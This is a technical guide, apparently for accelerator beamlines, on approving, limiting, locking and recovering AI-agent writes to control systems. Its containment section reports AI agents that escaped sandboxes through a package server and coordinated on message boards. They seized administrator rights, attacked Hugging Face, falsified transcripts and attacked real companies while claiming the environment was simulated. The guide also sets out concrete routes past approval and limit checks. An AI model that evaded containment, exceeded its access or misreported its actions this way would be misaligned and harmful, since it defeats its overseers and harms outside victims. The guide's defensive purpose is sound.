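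Approving each setting separately would have meant answering a prompt every 6 seconds for an hour, each with a gap value close to the previous one. Approving the whole scan makes more sense because the settings follow a simple pattern, but the operator has to know the range.

That range came from the first script, which searched the archived data. If the archive had contained a false value, the scan could have covered the wrong range, even though the first script had no write access. The agent wrote the limits directly into the scan script, so an operator could compare them with the device's normal range. If the script had loaded them from a file, the operator could not have seen them by reading the script.

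### What an operator can judge

An experienced operator can quickly judge a gap range, a step size or a waiting time, but will find it much harder to tell from a long program which PVs a loop will set, what happens if a reading fails, or where the devices will be at the end. The ALS request, for example, includes returning each device to its maximum gap but doesn't mention the gap the beamline was using before the scan. An operator reading the code line by line could easily overlook this, because the problem is a missing command.

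Approval screens can make such omissions easier or harder to notice. In Osprey's *Human Approval* guide, the example for scripts shows the code, the execution mode and a general warning that the code changes control-system settings. The warning doesn't include PV names or values. The example for direct writes is more helpful because it lists every PV and its new value.

Even so, an operator may need more information. In Osprey's *Hello World Tutorial*, the operator sees a prompt to set a magnet current to 150.0 and must answer yes or no. The prompt doesn't show the present current, so the operator can't tell whether the change is 1 A or 100 A. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that review becomes a formality when people see only the proposed action, without the data behind it or its possible consequences.

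A trial run in simulation could provide a better summary. Scripts that use Osprey's `write_channel()` function can run on a simulated control system as well as on EPICS. A facility could therefore run the scan in simulation, record every write and show the operator a summary like this one, which uses invented values:

```
Device            Insertion device 7
Present gap       22.4 mm
Scan range        14.0 to 38.0 mm
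Normal range      13.5 to 40.0 mm
Settings          60
Largest step      15.6 mm, at the start
Minimum time      6 minutes
Final gap         38.0 mm
```

The summary shows that the largest movement comes before the first measurement and that the device doesn't return to its original gap. Software outside the agent should prepare the summary, so that a model misled by a hidden instruction can't write a reassuring description of its own script.

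Simulated readings differ from real ones, so a script that reacts to the beam may choose different settings on the real machine. The simulation also has to shorten the waiting times, or it will take as long as the real scan.

### Ask less often

People may stop reading approval requests carefully if they receive too many. AWS warns that sending every action to a person causes fatigue and "rubber-stamp approvals", but this is general guidance without data. Rashidi describes a review of dozens of papers and deployed systems, which found that users faced either approval fatigue or uncontrolled autonomy, and that academic studies barely cover the approval methods companies use. Neither source measures how often operators approve a harmful script, so the case for fewer prompts rests mainly on judgement.

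Software can settle many requests without a person. In the tutorial, the magnet's limit is 300 A, so if the agent tries to set 500 A, Osprey rejects the request without prompting the operator.

Osprey's sources give different orders for these steps. The May 2026 paper places the limits check after the operator's approval, while the June architecture places it before approval and repeats it when carrying out the write. Checking first saves the operator from reviewing a request that will fail anyway, and the second check can catch a mistake if the operator has edited the value.

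A facility must also decide who may approve a request. According to the June documentation, the agent asks the user. At a beamline, the user could be the visitor who wants the scan. That visitor has little reason to refuse it and may not know how it affects other groups. The person on duty in the control room should decide on any request that could disturb the shared beam. A visitor can reasonably approve a scan of their own sample within limits set by beamline staff.

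Requests should expire after a few minutes if nobody answers. AWS lists missing time limits as another common mistake, because the agent's work can stall indefinitely. At an accelerator, an old request may also be unsafe, because an operator who returns after an hour could approve a script that the agent wrote for a different machine state. The software should reject expired requests and let the agent submit a new one with current readings.

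### Run exactly what the operator approved

A language model may write two different programs for the same request, so the service must not generate the code again after approval, or it could run a script that nobody reviewed. According to the May 2026 guide, Osprey keeps the script in the approval record and runs that copy.

The operator may also edit the script before approving it, but the guide's example then runs the edited script without repeating the text checks. Staff should add a second check, since an operator can make a typing error.

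The June design for scripts makes it harder to be sure that the submitted script matches the one the operator approved. The agent asks for confirmation in the conversation and then submits the script in a separate step. In between, it might correct an error, change a range or add a device without showing the operator the new version. A hook avoids this problem because it can display the script from the actual tool call.

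Osprey's `execute_file` tool runs a program already on disk. If the operator approves only the file name, the file's contents can still change before it runs. OpenClaw, an agent system that can run commands on a user's computer, guards against this. According to a copy of its documentation published by openskynet, an approval covers the exact command, the working directory and, where possible, one script file. If that file changes before execution, OpenClaw blocks the run. If the approval must be tied to one file and OpenClaw can't identify that file, it denies approval.

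OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that the computer running a command also enforces the approval. That computer is a good place to check the file, since the file has less time to change before it runs. The documentation calls this check a best effort because a program can load other files that the check doesn't cover.

A facility can use checksums in the same way. When the operator approves a script, the approval service records checksums for the script and its input files, along with the parameters and the version of the software image. Just before the run, the write service checks the current values against this record and blocks the run if anything differs. Osprey adds safety code around a script before running it, so the script's checksum should cover the text the operator saw. Staff can record the version of the added code separately.

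Security researchers call this kind of gap between a check and the action that follows a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. Rashidi cites a test of 66 tasks in which rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and combining tools reduced the share of affected runs only from 12% to 8%. Comparing checksums is more dependable for files because it doesn't rely on the agent, but it can't detect whether the machine has changed since the approval.

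Each approval should therefore cover one run and then expire. PORTICO, another system in Rashidi's survey, gives an agent permission for a single subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends. The same rule would suit an insertion-device scan. If the scan stops halfway, the device may be at any gap in its range, and rerunning the script could move it a long way. Osprey's December 2025 settings allowed up to three retries after a script failed. For a script that moves hardware, the operator should approve each retry after seeing the device's current position and any code changes.

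## Carry out approved writes on a shared instrument

A script that runs exactly as the operator approved it can still damage an instrument. It may calculate a wrong value during the run, make permitted moves in an unsafe order, or move a motor that someone else is using. Limits protect against wrong values, reviewed procedures protect against unsafe sequences, and locks protect against two controllers acting at once.

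### Limit each value

For example, a scan might move a sample motor from 0 to 29 mm and take a measurement at 30 points, 1 mm apart. If the script calculates each position from a sensor reading, one bad reading can send the motor to a wrong position that the operator could not have seen when approving the script.

Osprey can check each requested value against a file of limits, as Osprey's *Add a Connector* explains. In the example entry for a motor, positions must lie between −100 and 100, and no single move may exceed 2. For this scan, the units would be millimetres. Staff can also use the file as an allowlist by making Osprey refuse writes to any PV without an entry.

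Staff also choose what happens when a value breaks a limit. With the `error` setting, the write raises an error, which normally stops the script. With `skip`, Osprey issues a warning and skips the write, and the script continues. In a scan, this leaves the motor at the previous point while the script records a measurement for the next one, so `error` is the better choice for scans.

A limit on step size doesn't limit speed. If a faulty loop sends 50 commands a second, each 2 mm beyond the last, the commanded speed is 100 mm per second. The entries in Osprey's documentation have no field for a rate. pacsys' *MCP Server* describes a tool server for ACNET, Fermilab's control system, that can limit each device's range, step size and rate of change. The server rejects all writes until staff list the devices an agent may set.

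Du and colleagues also recommend limiting how often an agent can send commands. Hundreds of tiny moves could otherwise stay within every other limit and still overload a motor controller.

### Enforce the limits outside the script

When Osprey runs code locally, its replacement for `epics.caput()` catches accidental errors, but the generated code runs in the same process and can undo the replacement.

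When code uses Osprey's own write function, the connector, the software that translates requests for the control system, checks the limits. When the agent sets a single PV through the `channel_write` tool, the connector runs in the tool server, where generated code can't alter it. But scripts call `write_channel()` from their own process, and the connector's check apparently runs there too. That would make the check as easy to alter as the replaced `epics.caput()`.

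The limits file needs the same protection as Osprey's configuration file, because the example keeps it in the same project folder. The pacsys server has a similar weakness, because Claude Code normally starts it as a local program under the user's account. If generated code also runs under that account, it may be able to edit the limits or use the login credential that permits writes.

An IOC can enforce its own limits, which the script cannot change. In an EPICS analogue output record, which sends a number to a device, staff can set the lowest and highest output and limit how much the output can change each time the IOC processes the record. Lange (2024), in *Changing runtime limits with Channel Access*, warns that these records also have a second pair of limits that only set the range display programs show, so setting that pair alone does not restrict the device.

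The IOC changes a value outside the output limits to the nearest limit instead of refusing it. This can be dangerous. In an example from a 2002 message on the EPICS mailing list, a user wants to change a setting from 0.5 to 0.6 but types 60. If the upper limit is 10, the device jumps to 10. Limiting the change per update only makes the device move there gradually. The tool server should therefore reject values outside the range before they reach the IOC, which then provides a second layer of protection.

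Clients can also write to the fields that hold the output limits. An allowlist for the write gateway must exclude these fields, or an agent could raise a limit and then use the wider range.

| Where staff set the limit | What it can check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced write function in the script's process | The value, against the limits file | Other write functions; code that undoes the replacement |
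| Connector in the tool server | The PV, range and step size | Scripts that don't use the tool server |
| Write gateway | The PV and the client | A wrong value for a permitted PV |
| EPICS record | The range and the change per update | A wrong value within the range; a change to the limit fields |
| Motor controller's firmware | Travel, speed and acceleration | A collision with equipment the controller doesn't monitor |

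Du and colleagues recommend setting physical limits in the firmware or control layer wherever possible, and setting the rest in the tool server. Limits in the control layer also protect against human mistakes and errors in older scripts.

### Use reviewed procedures for risky sequences

Two permitted values can be dangerous together. A detector and a sample stage may each be within its permitted range and still collide. The control layer can block such combinations, but staff have to think of them in advance.

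A reviewed procedure avoids many such problems because its program fixes the order of the steps. The agent supplies only a few parameters, and the program checks them before it moves anything. For the motor scan, these could be the first and last positions, the number of points and the exposure time. The procedure would open the shutter only for measurements and close it if a measurement failed.

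The APS uses this approach to measure the electron beam's emittance, which describes how widely the electrons spread in position and direction. The agent selects a configuration, runs an existing routine that scans a magnet, and returns the fitted values with plots. It does not write the scan logic. Du and colleagues consider this more robust than free-form code wherever a validated routine exists, but they don't compare the error rates of the two.

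Using a routine makes the agent less flexible, because it can change only what the routine's parameters allow. If the beam size changed sharply between two magnet settings, the agent could add measurements there with a new script, but not with a routine that uses evenly spaced points. The insertion-device scan at the ALS depended on the agent writing its own script. If staff had first had to build and review a new procedure, they would have lost most of the time the agent saved.

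When staff repeat a measurement every week, reviewing the procedure soon saves more work than it takes. Free-form code, with tight limits and an operator present, may be more sensible for an unusual measurement. If the new script proves useful, staff can review it and release it as a procedure.

Hellert and colleagues describe an agent that tuned SLAC's X-ray laser with an existing optimisation program, choosing the algorithm, variables, ranges and objectives based on earlier runs. Configuring a run by hand can take an operator up to 15 minutes. The optimiser chooses new settings as results arrive, so a reviewer can approve the ranges beforehand but not the exact values. The ranges therefore deserve the closest attention at approval.

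Reviewed procedures protect the instrument only if the agent can't replace them. Many beamlines run their procedures with Bluesky, an open-source Python system in which a procedure is called a plan. Bluesky's *Run Engine Manager API* describes a command that uploads a script to the process that runs the plans. The script can add or replace plans and devices, and if it fails partway, its earlier changes remain. An agent that should run only reviewed plans must not have access to this command.

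### Let one controller act at a time

A write can also go wrong if someone else changes the setting before it runs. In an example from Osprey, a user asks for 0.5 A more in a corrector magnet, which steers the beam. The agent reads 1.2 A and asks for permission to set 1.7 A. Suppose another operator raises the current to 1.5 A while the request is waiting. The approved write would then add only 0.2 A and overwrite the other operator's setting.

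A lock prevents this by giving one user or program the sole right to change a device for a time. Everyone else's writes wait or fail. The agent should acquire the lock before it reads the current and hold the lock until it has confirmed the new value.

Du and colleagues recommend enforcing the lock at a point that agents, graphical interfaces, notebooks and scripts all go through, as close to the hardware as possible. The lock should record who holds it and which equipment it covers, expire safely if the holder fails, and let an operator revoke it. In *Lightfall*, for example, the agent and the graphical interface both reach hardware only through Ophyd, a Python library that represents devices. A lock in Ophyd could cover both, but it wouldn't stop a program that writes to EPICS directly.

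If a slow script's lock expires and the script later resumes, it could send a move command while the next user is working. The server that grants the lock should therefore also check it at every write and reject commands from a former holder.

At the APS accelerator, PVs show when an automated process is changing certain hardware and prevent another such process from starting. Osprey does not yet resolve conflicts between agents trying to use the same subsystem. Du and colleagues say this has not been a practical problem while write access is so restricted, but they expect to need a solution as the number of sessions grows.

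### How BAIT MCP handles reads and writes

At APS beamlines, BAIT MCP uses the Bluesky Queue Server to keep an agent from writing during a scan. Gavrilov, Caswell and colleagues explain in *Bluesky Queue Server for Beamline Control at NSLS-II* that the server keeps a queue of plans and runs them in a separate worker process. The RunEngine carries out the steps within that process. BAIT MCP contains no device software and only passes the agent's requests to the Queue Server. Dozens of APS beamlines organise their devices and plans the same way, so they can all use one tool server.

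While the 30-point scan is running, the agent can still read the motor's position, because background reads don't need the RunEngine. If the agent tries to move the motor, BAIT MCP submits the write as a foreground task, which uses the same single slot as plans. The scan occupies that slot, so the Queue Server rejects the write. The agent receives an error and can try again later or add a plan to the queue.

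Even reads need some care. Bluesky's documentation warns that background tasks can compete with a running plan for memory and processing time, and that they aren't guaranteed to be safe to run alongside it. The function behind BAIT MCP's read tool must therefore only read. An agent that could choose which functions run in the background might move hardware during a scan.

The slot also becomes free after each write. If an agent changes the X-ray energy and then moves a motor in two separate calls, another user's plan can start between them. Steps that need to run without interruption should therefore be in one plan.

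Du and colleagues note that the Queue Server can refuse only requests that pass through it, and that it doesn't detect another EPICS program, a command typed in a terminal or an operator moving the motor from a control panel. BAIT MCP therefore relies on the Queue Server being the instrument's only controller. A facility can get closer to that condition with access rules that let only the Queue Server's computer and a few operator stations write to the motor PVs.

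BAIT MCP also has no approval step, so its tools for setting a device and running a plan act as soon as the agent calls them. The developers left approval to the program that runs the agent, because separate prompts in every tool server could be inconsistent and operators might not see them. If staff connect a program that doesn't ask for approval, the agent can move hardware without review.

Generated code could also bypass the prompt. By default, BAIT MCP accepts connections only from its own computer, but a script on that computer could call it directly. Code might also use the Queue Server's direct connection, which has no authentication or access control, according to Gavrilov and colleagues. The server's web interface has both. The analysis sandbox should therefore have no network route to BAIT MCP or to either Queue Server interface.

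### Read back the result

The Queue Server's refusal prevents conflicting commands, but an accepted command can still fail at the device. After a write, Osprey can skip the check, wait for the control system to report that it has processed the write, or read the value back and compare it with the request. It waits for the report by default and recommends reading back critical settings. Each readback takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, so one per point would add no more than 3 seconds to a 30-point scan.

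For a motor, staff should give the comparison a fixed tolerance, such as the 0.1 in Osprey's example entry. Osprey's example default is 0.1% of the value, which is 0.029 mm at the last point but zero at the first, where the position is 0 mm, so even a tiny measurement error there would fail the check.

Staff should also make sure the check uses the measured position. A PV that holds the requested position may show 16 mm even if the motor has jammed at 15 mm. A slow motor may still be moving when Osprey reads its position, so the script has to wait until the move ends. If the check fails, `write_channel()` reports this in its result. The script must read that result and stop, or it will continue measuring in the wrong place.

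### Let an operator stop the scan

Suppose an operator sees a problem at point 17 of a 30-point scan. The obvious command may not stop the motor. For example, stopping the queue only prevents the next plan from starting. The current scan would still measure its remaining 13 points, which would take almost 8 minutes at 36 seconds per point.

The table shows what the main Bluesky commands would do. A checkpoint is a point from which a plan can safely resume, and cleanup means the plan's final steps, such as closing the shutter.

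| Command | Effect on the scan at point 17 |
|---|---|
| Stop the queue | The scan runs to point 30, and no further plan starts |
| Lock the server | The scan continues, but other clients need a key to control the server |
| Deferred pause | The scan continues to the next checkpoint and pauses |
| Immediate pause | The scan normally pauses within a second and can resume from the last checkpoint |
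| Stop, after a pause | Bluesky performs cleanup, keeps the data and marks the scan as successful |
| Abort, after a pause | Bluesky performs cleanup, keeps the data and marks the scan as aborted |
| Halt, after a pause | The scan ends without cleanup |
| Destroy the environment | The server terminates the worker process, so cleanup can't run |

An immediate pause followed by an abort is usually the best choice. According to the Bluesky documentation, the RunEngine also stops every motor it has used when it pauses. The stop command would record an incomplete scan as successful, so an analysis agent that checked only this label might treat 17 points as the full set.

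The server's lock can hinder the operator. Bluesky designed it for situations such as a scientist entering the experimental hutch to change a sample while remote users and agents are connected, not for access control. The lock stays in place when the server restarts. While the environment is locked, the operator needs the key of whoever locked it even to pause a scan. Staff can configure an emergency key, but it only unlocks the server, so the operator must then send the pause separately. An agent should therefore not be able to lock the environment, and operators should have a stop control that works without the Queue Server.

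### End write permission on time

An approval that covers a single run also needs a time limit, in case the run never finishes. The example scan takes 18 minutes, so the operator could set the limit at 25. If the facility's access rules tie the agent's write access to a PV, a timer in the control system can revoke that access by resetting the PV, even if the agent has crashed.

If the agent's write permission expires during a scan, the next move is blocked and the scan can't finish. The write service should start a scan only if it can finish before the permission expires. Stopping a motor through EPICS also requires a write, so the facility's emergency-stop program needs its own permission that doesn't expire when the agent's does.

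### Recover when the script dies halfway

Suppose the scan is a free-form script instead of a Bluesky plan, and Osprey still has its default time limit of 10 minutes. The first 16 points take 576 seconds. Osprey kills the script 24 seconds later, during the 17th measurement, with the motor at 16 mm and the shutter open. A killed script can't run its own cleanup code, so X-rays keep hitting the same spot on the sample until something else closes the shutter.

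The write service can prevent this failure by comparing the expected running time with the limit before it starts the script. For other crashes, it should run a fixed recovery procedure as soon as the script's process ends. For this scan, the procedure would stop the motor, close the shutter and record the motor's position. A shutter controller with its own maximum exposure time would still protect the sample if the computer running the write service failed.

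The procedure should not automatically send the motor back to its starting position. The script may have stopped because the motor hit something, and moving it again could worsen the damage. The safe state depends on the device. A motor can usually stop where it is, but cutting the current in a storage-ring magnet could lose the beam, so holding the last good value may be safer.

Once an operator has checked the equipment, the motor can return to 0 mm. With a step limit of 2 mm, a single 16 mm move would fail, so the return takes eight moves. Staff should test this sequence in advance so that nobody has to switch off the limits during a recovery.

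Before resending a request, the agent must also check whether the first one was carried out. Du and colleagues point out that a missing reply doesn't prove that the server never received the request. The Queue Server is guaranteed to keep each task's result for only 120 seconds after the task finishes, so an agent that reconnects later may get "not found" for a move that the motor completed. If the agent then repeats a relative move of 1 mm, the motor will end up 1 mm too far along. The agent should read the measured position first and request absolute positions.

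The group may be able to keep the first 16 measurements and continue from point 17. But the open shutter has given that spot a larger dose of X-rays than the others, so a scientist should decide whether to repeat the point, leave it out or start again on a fresh part of the sample.

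## Learn from documented containment failures

A containment failure occurs when an agent or its code accesses or changes something that its environment should have kept out of reach. A fixed recovery procedure works for a script that stayed within its permissions until it stopped unexpectedly, but it does little good after a containment failure.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed reports on containment failures by their own agents, and Hugging Face, which hosts shared models and datasets, published one as a victim. None of these failures happened at a scientific facility, and most occurred in security tests for which the companies had switched off some safeguards. But a beamline that runs generated code may depend on all four of the boundaries that failed: a package server, a network setting, a program that opens data files and a shared operating-system kernel.

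### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI ran each agent's code in its own container. Many containers had no internet connection, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research network. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to download packages. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes this arrangement as a precaution, since no container needed to contact a public package index.

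Agents first tried to get out while doing ordinary tasks. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to Google Drive files it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory, the package server, fetch the files. This failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through it.

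The July incident began with tests on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent has to exploit a given weakness to retrieve secret text, called the flag. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally block such work. It tested the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be especially persistent.

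The table shows how many chances OpenAI had to stop the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | A team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around this time, but the leaders of the July response did not understand their significance |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on Artifactory | A monitoring tool reported a scan of network ports; on-call staff traced it to a security test and let the test continue |
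| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nobody connected this activity to a break-in until 20 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's own computing clusters | A monitoring tool reported unusual use of Artifactory's accounts; staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

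At Hugging Face, the agents started with login tokens that users had accidentally made public, 14 of them in a single dataset, and used these together with flaws in the company's software. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one server, they had administrator-level access across several clusters. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud services and the company's messaging platform.

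METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the July message board. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

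The investigators disagree about what the agents were after. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later Hugging Face timeline, covering about 17,600 actions, that describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right flag but assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores. A facility that protects only what an agent might sensibly want would therefore have overlooked this target.

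Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the break-in. The company announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents after finding Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored. This was 12 days after the agents had first regained internet access.

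OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment and now requires small virtual machines there. High-risk code now has two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The attack had spread over a weekend, so the company also changed its alerts to reach a staff member within minutes on any day.

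Much of this account comes from OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report. The investigators also left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. METR did not check OpenAI's technical report, but Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from logs on a sandbox that the attacking agents had used, and it also traces the attack to OpenAI's test.

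In the tomography layout described earlier, the job service is in much the same position as Artifactory, because it accepts requests from every agent and can contact machines that the agents can't. Suppose staff later add an option, at visitors' request, to download reference data from any web address. Every agent would then have a route to the internet, even though nobody had changed the firewall.

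The job service therefore needs its own rules for outgoing connections, which permit only Slurm and the storage the service uses. Its requests should have no field for an address or a free-form path. Staff can supply reference data separately, as they do with calibration files.

### A reader credential that could write

The agents installed packages from Artifactory with a shared credential that OpenAI describes as a reader credential. But it also let them save files, so they could build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. In late June, they used a flaw in the server to gain administrator rights with the same credential.

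OpenAI's repair in early July removed the credential and blocked the known flaw, but agents on the rebuilt server still wrote messages by putting them in the names of folders in a cache. According to METR, they needed only the minimal permission to install packages. METR's investigators understood that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users from communicating. A cache stores new items when clients request them, so even a read request can change what the next client sees.

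OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The repair had dealt with one way of misusing the server, but the agents still shared a server that kept traces of their requests and could reach the internet.

A facility can easily create similar channels. An archive service might save each query under a name the user chooses, or a job service might let every agent list the jobs in the queue. Two companies may be using neighbouring beamlines, and one could learn something from the other's job name, such as `battery_cathode_batch7`, even if it cannot open the job's files. Each agent should therefore see only its own session's jobs, files and cached results. If a shared cache is needed for speed, staff can fill it in advance and make it read-only for everyone else.

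Separate credentials for each session would also have limited the damage at OpenAI. Many agents shared one credential, so staff could not revoke it for one agent without disrupting the others. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends minimal rights and short-lived credentials for accounts used by programs. It describes both as old lessons that apply whether the intruder is a person or a model. At a beamline, a credential could expire at the end of the group's shift.

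### A network connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own security tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six of the runs. The boundary was missing in these incidents, so the agents did not have to break through it.

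Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. In each test, the agent had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a flag. The instructions stated that it had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, so the machines were connected to the internet, and when the agents searched for their targets, they found real companies.

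Anthropic later added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a longer assessment.

| Model | What it reached | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of outside organisations, after it had been unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target; it took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | It identified the company as real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and continued |
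| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published on PyPI, the public index of Python packages; it then entered a security company's database | It kept stating that the environment was simulated |
| Internal research model | One company's application, after it had scanned about 9,000 targets | It eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed any of this at the time, and neither had the two affected companies that Anthropic could reach in July. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and found the three incidents the next day. But the search, which an AI agent had helped with, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting records for METR, about seven months after the January incident.

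Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records from many kinds of tests and training. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but the first search had shown that a review by Claude can miss cases. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic also plans to assess a further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

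Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that everything they saw was simulated. In its later assessment, it found that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

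In a simulated copy of this test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the copy really was a simulation.

For a facility, the closest parallel is a simulated control system, where staff may well tell an agent that it is free to experiment. If one address in the configuration points to the production gateway by mistake, the agent could end up experimenting on real magnets. It can't detect the mistake from the PV names if the simulator copies the machine's names, and it may explain away other signs, such as unusually noisy readings. The simulator should therefore run on a network with no route to the machine. Its PVs could also have a prefix that no real device uses, so that a misdirected write changes nothing.

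The case of Anthropic and Irregular also shows how two organisations can leave a gap in containment. A beamline group may assume that the computing centre blocks internet access for its jobs, while the centre assumes that the group has switched off networking in the container. One named person should be responsible for the connection and confirm from inside the container that it is closed. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners who run its unreleased models without the usual filters, and it believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

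### Files that another program opens

Even a sandbox that works perfectly can let out a file that harms the next program to open it. The intrusion at Hugging Face started this way, on servers that open and process the datasets that users upload. Those servers had credentials for other parts of the production system.

Hugging Face's disclosure describes how a dataset could make a server run code through either a loading program that came with the dataset or a template in a configuration file. OpenAI's report adds a weakness that required no code. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in a separate file. The server followed such a reference to one of its own files and returned the contents, including credentials, as if they belonged to the dataset.

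This weakness matters especially at beamlines, where HDF5 is a common format for detector images. A results service that accepts HDF5 as plain data also needs to check each file for references to other files. It can accept references to files in the same results folder and refuse all others. Refusing every file with an outside reference would cause trouble, because some detectors write one master file that points to many image files.

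Staff should also check any programs that automatically open new files. Many facilities have a data portal that creates a preview image of each file. If the portal does this under an account that can read every group's data, it is exposed in the same way as Hugging Face's servers. The preview program could run in its own sandbox, with only that file mounted and no credentials or network access, so that a malicious file could not use the program to reach anything else.

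Notebooks carry a similar risk. Their saved output can include web scripts as well as plots, and a browser may run the scripts when someone opens the notebook. Jupyter normally blocks scripts from a notebook that the user has not marked as trusted. Visitors should not mark an agent's notebook as trusted just to make an interactive plot appear. They can view a PNG copy of the plot without trusting the notebook.

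The security company in the Mythos 5 incident had a scanner that installs new PyPI packages and checks them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated the packages as safe to install, so the malicious code ran and sent out the company's credentials. A facility that scans packages before adding them to its offline set could make the same mistake. Its scanner handles the least trusted files, so it needs a sandbox at least as strict as the one for analysis code.

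Software images need protection as well. In July, OpenAI's agents got Artifactory to store an image of their own under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. A job service that selects images by name alone cannot detect such a swap, but it can refuse the wrong image if it compares the image's checksum with a recorded value before each job.

### The shared operating-system kernel

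On 19 July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests found that the Linux version on the underlying machine had a recently published flaw. They used it to escape from an Artifactory container and take full control of the machine. From there they moved through the connected cluster. OpenAI later rebuilt the cluster, along with its database and storage.

The flaw was already public, so the delay in installing a fix contributed to the weakness. Beamline computers may get such fixes slowly because updating the operating-system kernel usually requires a restart, which nobody wants during an experiment. A separate node for agent jobs makes updates easier because staff can let the current job finish and restart the node without touching the detector's computers.

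An earlier event gives a better idea of which layers help. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. It got out only by exploiting Artifactory. The network controls worked even though the agent had administrator rights inside the virtual machine, because the controls were outside that machine.

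These two cases don't show whether containers or virtual machines are safer, but they support the earlier advice to enforce network rules outside the sandbox and keep agent jobs off the control network. If an agent escapes the sandbox onto a node that can reach only one group's files and Slurm, the group may lose its data, but the accelerator is safe.

### Stop and clean up after a failure

OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced the 27 June alert to a security test but advised that nobody needed to stop the test, and the agents kept their administrator rights for another week. The staff apparently thought that knowing which program had caused the activity was reason enough to let it continue. A facility could make the same mistake, since an agent's strange network traffic will usually turn out to come from a legitimate user's analysis.

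OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A facility can adopt an even stricter rule for analysis sandboxes, because when staff stop a reconstruction, the group loses some computing time but the detector keeps collecting data. Staff who stop a script that moves hardware also have to run its recovery procedure.

After a containment failure, deleting the accounts and files that staff can see may not be enough, and at OpenAI it would not have been. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories that had served as message boards. But the day before, agents from a different model had found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache, which let them create new administrator credentials at any time.

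After a containment failure, a facility should rebuild the affected computers from clean images and replace every key those computers could have reached. It should also save a copy of shared scratch space and caches for the investigation, then delete them. Staff should check results from the affected period against the raw data's checksums. If the code could have written to the calibration folder, staff should restore that folder before anyone repeats an analysis.

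Investigators need records that the agent could not have changed. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so the service outside the sandbox should keep its own log of what it ran.

When Hugging Face examined the intrusion, it first tried to use commercial language models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because the logs were full of attack commands, so staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, and ran it on the company's own computers. Running it there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

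A facility whose agents depend on an outside provider could be in the same position at a bad moment. Unless it already runs local models, as the ALS does, it could choose one in advance and test it on an old security log, which takes an afternoon.

### How far the cases apply to data analysis

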